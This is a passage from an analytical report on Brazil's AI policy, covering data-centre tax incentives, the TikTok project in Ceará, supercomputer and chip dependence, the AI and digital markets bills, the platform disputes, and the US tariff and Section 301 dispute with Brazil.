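The government has also tried to attract private data centres. Santos says that 60% of Brazil's processing happens abroad, and imported servers are expensive in Brazil partly because of taxes. In September 2025 Lula signed a provisional measure creating Redata, a special tax regime that suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment, including import duty where no Brazilian equivalent existed.

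In return, companies had to reserve at least 10% of their computing capacity for the domestic market, invest 2% of the value of their subsidised purchases in Brazilian research, run on clean electricity and use no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The government relaxed some of these requirements for poorer regions.

Redata was a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but expires unless Congress turns it into law. The Chamber of Deputies passed a replacement bill just before Redata lapsed in February 2026, but the Senate did not vote on it in time. The constitution barred Lula from reissuing the measure that year, so new projects cannot receive the incentives without a new law. Senators have meanwhile held hearings on PL 3018/2024, a separate bill to regulate AI data centres, according to Senado Federal records.

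The 10% condition is the part of Redata that matters most for Lula's argument, but it is weak. A foreign company could have used the other 90% to serve customers abroad, while Brazil provided the land, the electricity and the tax break.

### TikTok in Ceará

One example is a large data centre in Caucaia, beside the port of Pecém in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Its customer will be TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Omnia, which belongs to the Brazilian investment firm Pátria, is developing the site with Casa dos Ventos, a Brazilian wind-power company, and they aim to open it in 2027. In December 2025, TikTok put the investment at more than R$200 billion, almost nine times the budget of the PBIA. The project does not depend on Redata because it is in an export-processing zone with its own tax breaks.

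The first phase will draw about 300 megawatts, of which the computers will use about 200. Casa dos Ventos is to supply the power from new wind farms, which suits a region that sometimes produces more wind and solar power than the grid can carry. The developers say a closed cooling system will limit water use to about 30,000 litres a day. If that figure proves accurate, it is far below the 240,000 litres or so that Redata's ceiling would have allowed a site of this size. Residents have reason to want it checked, since Caucaia has often declared drought emergencies.

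TikTok has promised more than 4,000 jobs, but that number includes construction and indirect employment. Data centres need few people once they are running.

The Anacé, an Indigenous people who live nearby, object that nobody gave them the proper consultation that the ILO's convention on Indigenous peoples requires. They and other critics also complain that the state environmental agency licensed the project based on a simplified study instead of a full impact assessment. The project's defenders answer that it stands in an established industrial zone. That is relevant to the choice of land but does not settle whether the Anacé had a right to be consulted.

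Brazil gains investment, construction work and a buyer for its wind power. It also gains some legal leverage, since its courts can enforce orders against equipment on Brazilian soil. But ByteDance will decide what the computers do, and their location will give Brazilian universities no special claim on them. The amount of computing power located in Brazil would increase greatly, but Chinese operators would run almost all of the added capacity.

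### How far the money goes

The PBIA totals $4.4 billion over five years, including loans. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had spent about $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year. Brazil therefore cannot compete at the frontier with this budget, and it would remain far behind even with a much larger one.

The supercomputer is also small compared with the largest private machines. Brazil intends to spend about $185 million on it, and FACC's original terms limit it to 3 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues, who compiled a list of AI supercomputers, estimated that the hardware of xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion and that it needed 300 megawatts in March 2025. Santos said the Brazilian machine would be among the ten most powerful in the world, which is conceivable only if the ranking leaves out most private machines.

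Vilela gives its planned capacity as 7,200 petaflops, compared with 27 for Santos Dumont. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. The comparison probably overstates the new machine's advantage, because engineers usually rate scientific computers on more precise arithmetic than AI requires. The new machine would still be a very large improvement for Brazilian researchers.

Lula's best reply is that Brazil does not need frontier models for the uses he described on 11 August. A health ministry can summarise medical records or answer questions about benefits with a much smaller model. FACC's terms allow for this by covering small and specialised language models as well as large ones.

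A rough calculation supports him. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, and FACC uses the same rule to test the machine's efficiency. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens would need about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The new machine would finish in under five days if it ran at 30% of its advertised speed. If that advertised speed is for less precise arithmetic than the training uses, the run might take several times longer but would still be manageable. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration asked developers to report their models in 2023, would occupy the whole machine for about a year and a half.

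Adapting an existing model costs even less. Ramon Pires and colleagues, in *Sabiá* (2023), took open models trained mostly on English and continued training them on Portuguese text, using 3% or less of the original computing budget. The adapted models clearly outperformed the English-centred and multilingual models they were compared with on 14 Portuguese datasets. The best one roughly matched GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model.

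That is good evidence that a modest budget can buy improvements in Portuguese. But newer general-purpose models have also become much better at Portuguese, so a Brazilian model has to keep beating them to justify its cost. Sabiá also began with models from abroad, including Meta's LLaMA. Brazil can afford to train such models further, but it still relies on others to pay for the initial training.

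### Imported chips and foreign clouds

Brazil also depends on foreign companies for hardware. It does not make advanced AI chips, so the processors in both new systems will be foreign. FACC amended its tender to give 20% of the score to production in Brazil and only 10% to price. But Queiroz points out that a supplier can assemble equipment in Brazil while a foreign company keeps control of the chips inside. The extra weight may therefore help Brazilian factories without making the country less dependent on foreign companies for the most important component.

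Foreign governments can also interfere with the supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including Brazil. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply, and Brazil had no say in either decision. Using Huawei carries a different risk, because the United States restricts the company's access to American technology and has warned companies around the world about using its AI chips. The United States has also put iFlytek on a trade blacklist, citing its role in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. That makes iFlytek an awkward partner for a government that associates digital sovereignty with democracy.

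Buying from both the United States and China reduces the risk that one government could cut off Brazil's entire supply. But it does not halve Brazil's dependence, because software written for Nvidia's chips has to be adapted to run on Huawei's. Moving a model would take engineers time, and Brazil would have to pay to maintain expertise in both.

Owning a supercomputer with foreign parts still gives Brazil more control than renting one. A ministry could lose a rented service the same day an American company cut it off, but a supercomputer in Macaíba would keep working without its supplier until parts failed or the software became obsolete. FACC wrote its original terms with this in mind. They bar the supplier from sending data out of the system or installing remote updates without permission, and they guarantee Brazil a permanent licence for the essential software. The supplier must also train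 Brazilian engineers, with at least half of the course on skills they could use on another company's equipment.

The temporary arrangements are weaker. The supplier must provide some computing power before the main machine arrives, but the amended terms let it use a cloud service. Queiroz found no clear requirement that this capacity be in Brazil, so engineers could begin building a sovereign model on servers abroad.

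The government cloud raises a similar problem. Serpro and Dataprev can keep public data in Brazil, but much of the technology they use to run cloud services comes from foreign companies. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even when it is stored in another country. Storing data in Brazil therefore offers limited protection. If Serpro's own staff operate the system and hold the only encryption keys, an American supplier may have nothing readable to hand over. But if the supplier manages the system remotely, Brazil gains little beyond local storage.

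No country can realistically expect complete independence in AI. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch machines. Each of those countries can withhold something the others need, whereas Brazil so far has little in the AI supply chain that a supplier would miss. Its large market and clean electricity give it some bargaining power, but the Ceará project shows how easily it can sell that electricity without asking for much computing power in return.

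## Regulating AI and platforms in Brazil, and the dispute with the United States

Brazil will keep buying most of its AI and digital services from abroad for years, but it can regulate the companies that sell them. Lula's third remedy is to do so on the principles that conduct illegal offline should be illegal online, and that every company operating in Brazil, Brazilian or foreign, must obey Brazilian law. He repeated the second principle in July 2025, in his reply to Donald Trump's threat of a 50% tariff.

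Few people openly dispute that companies must obey the law, but the rule about offline and online conduct is harder to apply than it sounds. When a newspaper prints a libel, an editor has chosen to print it, whereas a social network carries millions of posts that no employee has read. Somebody has to decide whether the company is liable for such a post, when that liability begins, and who judges whether the post is illegal.

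Lula himself has decided few of Brazil's rules on AI and platforms. A senator introduced the general AI bill, and the child protection law also began in the Senate. The Supreme Court suspended X and changed the rules on platforms' liability. The government's two main proposals are a bill on digital markets and a companion to the AI bill. This limited what Lula could offer in the dispute with Washington, because a president cannot overturn a court ruling as part of a deal.

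### What the AI bill contains

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, working from a draft by a commission of jurists. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, much as the European Union's AI Act does, and would ban the riskiest uses. For example, Brasil de Fato reported that public authorities could not build systems that score people's social behaviour and use the score to restrict their access to services in an "illegitimate or disproportionate" way. High-risk uses, such as selecting candidates in university entrance exams, would require an impact assessment. The risk level depends on the use as well as the technology. Brasil de Fato gives the example of facial recognition, which could be low risk for unlocking a phone and high risk for watching a crowd.

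People would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. If a high-risk system affected them, they could ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a person review it. Developers would have to disclose which protected works they had used in training and pay for commercial use, and authors could refuse. Non-commercial research, journalism and teaching would be exempt.

The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate a national system of regulators, and existing agencies would keep the main role in their own sectors. Fines could reach 2% of a group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation. A fine that size would hurt a Brazilian start-up but matter little to Google. Large companies would probably worry more about the power to suspend a system.

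### The deal in the Senate

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, drafted the final text. He belonged to the Liberal Party, the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro. On 5 December 2024 he removed two provisions on "information integrity" to get the opposition's support in committee. One would have allowed a system to be classed as high risk because it posed a risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism. The other, Article 31, would have required developers to look for and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity before putting a system on the market.

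Gomes kept information integrity as one of the bill's founding principles. Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, had objected that the deleted passages threatened free speech. The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December without a roll call. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) records four senators against it.

André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology institute in Recife and belongs to the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Agência Brasil that the deal had weakened the text. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, replied that Gomes had removed a rather confusing provision and left the principle intact. Fernandes acknowledged that the change might make little difference because the principle remained. But a principle mainly helps judges interpret other rules, and Rodrigues's reply does not address the loss of Article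 31's requirement that every developer complete a task before selling anything.

The senators had also taken social networks' recommendation algorithms off the bill's high-risk list. Lula's allies voted for the bill, although he blames these algorithms for political radicalisation and complains about them more than any other AI system.

### Delay in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill, PL 2338, to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. A special committee held hearings through the rest of the year, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right Progressistas as rapporteur. In December 2025 the government added a companion bill to set up the national system for AI regulation and governance. Under the constitution, only the president can propose laws that give federal agencies new duties. Because PL 2338 came from a senator, a company could have challenged the regulator's powers in court,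 and the companion bill was meant to prevent such a challenge.

On 9 June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, said that Ribeiro's report was unfinished and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By July the leaders had postponed the vote until after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other bills attached to it (Senado Federal, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*). At the start of December, almost two years after the Senate approved the bill, the Chamber still had not voted on it and Brazil had no general AI law.

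Meanwhile, deputies have been advancing smaller bills. In June the Chamber's science committee approved one on consumers' rights, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). If such bills pass first, the general law may have less left to cover.

The delay does not necessarily help companies. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes firms that had no general AI law to follow but had to comply immediately with the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign. Courts and agencies will keep making rules for particular cases whether or not Congress acts.

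### Which bill deals with concentration?

PL 2338 mostly regulates what people do with AI, whoever owns it. A hospital would have the same duties whether its diagnostic system came from the United States or Brazil. The bill could slightly favour the largest companies, since they can spread the cost of lawyers and assessments over far more customers.

Copyright is the exception. Lula complained in New Delhi that companies take data without an equivalent return, and the bill's copyright provisions would make them pay for some of it. The money would go to authors, musicians and publishers, but not to the much larger number of people whose messages and clicks are also valuable. Developers who train their models abroad may also argue that Brazilian copyright law does not apply to them, an argument Brazilian developers could not make. The bill does, however, take a developer's size into account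 in setting payments.

The digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, directly targets concentration. Lula's government sent it to Congress in September 2025, and the Chamber passed it by 311 votes to 160 on 3 December 2026, after postponing the vote in November. It now needs the Senate's approval. Abrão (2026) reports in *Câmara aprova projeto que amplia poder estatal sobre big techs* that the bill met resistance from the opposition, centrist parties and big tech companies.

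Under ordinary competition law, the competition authority, Cade, has to prove that a company abused its position, which can take years. The bill would let Cade set rules for the largest platforms without first proving a violation (Ribeiro, 2026, *House to vote on Big Tech rules*). A new department inside Cade would first examine whether a company was "systemically relevant". To qualify, the company's group would need annual revenue of more than R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil, and would have to act as a gatekeeper or control a digital ecosystem. Other tests cover network effects (a service gaining value as more people use it), control of data, other businesses' dependence on the company and barriers to new competitors. Meta, Amazon, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft all have enough revenue (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência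 de mercados digitais*).

After designating a company, Cade would set its duties in a separate proceeding. It could require a platform to explain how it ranks search results, let users move their data elsewhere free of charge or offer a neutral choice of default services. It could also stop the platform from favouring its own products. Designated companies would have to tell Cade about mergers in advance, including ones too small for the usual notification rules.

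Several of these powers could matter for AI. Google and Microsoft can put their assistants in front of people who already use their phones, browsers and office software, and Cade could make them give rivals a fair chance. The merger rule would give Cade early notice when a large company set out to buy a promising AI start-up. Easier data transfer would also make it easier to switch providers, which would reduce one source of Brazil's dependence. But the tests were designed for platforms. A company like OpenAI, which mainly sells access to a model, has enough revenue to qualify, but Cade might struggle to show that its business depends on network effects. The bill could weaken big tech's control over how AI reaches Brazilians, but it would not bring chips or model development to Brazil.

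The industry objects mainly to the bill's cost. The Latin American Internet Association (ALAI), which represents companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta, said the bill copies the European model and brings "the same risks" for investment, innovation and consumers. La Nación's *Cámara baja del Congreso brasileño aprueba regulación de mercados digitales* reports that technology companies also said it would raise their operating costs substantially. The bill's supporters can answer that it spares small companies and that a start-up may gain from access to a platform that now shuts it out. The government also cites Germany, Japan and Britain, which have recently changed their competition laws for digital markets.

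Companies have a stronger cost objection to PL 2338, because it covers small developers. A health start-up might have to pay for an impact assessment before it had earned anything. Supporters can reply that the heavier duties apply only where a mistake could deprive someone of a job, a university place or proper treatment. Whether that protection is worth the expense depends on how many systems regulators class as high risk, which nobody can know yet.

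### The platform disputes

Congress tried to regulate social networks before the Supreme Court did. In May 2023 the Chamber of Deputies was about to vote on a bill known as the fake news bill, which Lula's government supported. Google posted a message against the bill on its Brazilian search page. The Chamber's president took the bill off the agenda, and deputies never voted on it. Evangelical and pro-Bolsonaro deputies also opposed it, so Google's campaign may not have been decisive. Still, Google used its own product to try to influence a law about itself, which is close to what Lula means by domination.

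In 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who was leading inquiries into online attacks on Brazilian democracy, ordered X to block a number of accounts. X's owner, Elon Musk, refused and closed the company's Brazilian office, which left X without the legal representative that Brazilian law requires. On 30 August Moraes suspended X throughout the country, and a panel of five justices unanimously upheld the order. X eventually blocked the accounts, appointed a representative and paid its fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October. Lula defended the court but did not order the suspension.

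Moraes had also threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who used a virtual private network to reach X. Critics objected to the threatened fines, to the secrecy of many of his orders, and to one judge having so much control over both the investigation and the penalties. His defenders point to the panel's vote and to the January 2023 attack on government buildings in Brasília, which followed months of online agitation.

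X, a powerful foreign company, eventually obeyed Brazilian law, so Lula's claim that platforms stand above the law is too strong. But Brazil could manage without X. Its users lost a social network for five weeks, while its hospitals and banks kept running. If a court blocked a cloud service that a ministry runs on, it would harm the ministry more than the supplier.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court expanded platforms' liability for what their users post. Under Brazil's internet law of 2014, a platform was usually liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. The justices ruled eight to three that this provision was partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable if they leave up criminal content after someone notifies them. They also have to act without notice against the gravest material, such as child sexual abuse and incitement to terrorism, and can be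 liable if their systems for doing so fail. The justices kept the court-order requirement for defamation.

The ruling is close to Lula's principle and exposes a difficulty with it. A company that faces damages for leaving a post up, and usually no penalty for taking it down, will remove some lawful posts to be safe. Keeping the old rule for defamation reduces this danger where politicians would be most tempted to complain about their critics. Researchers could measure how much lawful speech platforms remove in practice if the platforms published their removals.

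Children's safety produced much wider agreement. In August 2025 the influencer Felca published a video about the sexualisation of children online, and within weeks Congress passed a bill that Senator Alessandro Vieira had introduced in 2022. Lula signed it on 17 September, the same day he sent the digital markets bill to Congress. The child safety law requires reliable age checks, links the social media accounts of under-16s to a parent or guardian, and allows fines of up to R$50 million per violation. Lula called for regulation again in his victory speech in October 2026.

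### The American response

The 50% tariff that Trump threatened to impose on Brazil in July 2025 had little to do with trade. In the letter announcing it, he complained about the prosecution of Bolsonaro for attempting a coup, Brazilian court orders to American social networks, and a trade deficit. He was wrong about the deficit, because the United States has had a goods surplus with Brazil for years (Price, 2026, *US imposing a 25% tariff on some Brazilian imports starting July 22*). In August he added 40 percentage points to the 10% duty he had imposed in April, bringing the rate on many Brazilian goods to 50%. He exempted coffee, beef and other foods that November, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law he had used did not allow such tariffs.

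By then his administration had a second case under way. On 15 July 2025, US Trade Representative (USTR) Jamieson Greer opened an investigation into Brazil's "attacks on American social media companies" and other practices (USTR, 2025). He opened it under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that the USTR finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. The opening notice in the Federal Register cites the Brazilian court's vote on platform liability as an example.

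On 1 June 2026 Greer ruled against Brazil on six grounds. USTR (2026) lists digital trade and electronic payments first, followed by preferential tariffs, anti-corruption enforcement, intellectual property, access for American ethanol and illegal deforestation. The digital findings concern both orders to remove content from American social networks and Brazil's favourable treatment of Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders* (2026). An additional 25% duty on certain Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July. Coffee, beef, orange juice, some energy products and aircraft parts are exempt.

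Digital rules were a prominent stated ground throughout, but AI was not among the six headings. The US government imposed a single duty for all six findings, so nobody can tell how much of the duty Brazil would avoid by changing its platform rules. Other motives may have mattered more. Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed Lula's "ego" and said he had not negotiated in good faith. Lula blamed Flávio Bolsonaro, his opponent in the election, who had recently visited Washington.

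The American complaint has some substance. American companies own most of the large social networks, so the new liability falls mostly on them, and secret orders are hard for any company to contest. Brazil replied in its first submission to the investigation, in August 2025, that its rules apply equally to Brazilian and foreign companies and that trade disputes belong at the World Trade Organization. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued in its *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043* (2025) that there was no legal basis for sanctions and asked Greer to close the case.

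### Has the pressure changed Brazilian policy?

So far there is little sign that it has. The Supreme Court's ruling on liability stands. The United States also imposed financial sanctions on Moraes in July 2025, but the court still convicted Bolsonaro that September. Lula signed the child protection law and proposed the digital markets bill while the 50% tariff was in force. The Chamber passed the markets bill more than four months after the 25% duty began, even though Washington calls its rules a trade barrier, as Ribeiro notes in the headline.

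US pressure can also keep proposals from being introduced. In 2025 the government had a draft on harmful online content but did not send it to Congress with the digital markets bill, and the bill the Chamber passed has no rules on content moderation. Domestic resistance is enough to explain the omission, since the fake news bill failed in the same Chamber in 2023, long before the tariffs, though fear of the US response might also explain it. Domestic factors are also enough to explain the delay to PL 2338, for which Motta gave only domestic reasons.

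Brazil also lost fairly little by standing firm. The exemptions protected several of its most important exports to the United States, and standing up to Trump did Lula no obvious harm with voters. Above all, the United States used tariffs and did not restrict cloud services, software or chips, which Brazil would find much harder to replace than export sales. Lula's government has shown that it can keep its digital laws under commercial pressure, but it has not had to defend them against a threat to cut off Brazil's access to technology.

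La Nación reports that the United States is considering further surcharges on Brazilian goods. Senators can now weigh the risk of these surcharges when they vote on the digital markets bill, which will be harder to pass in the Senate than in the Chamber if the United States imposes them before the vote.
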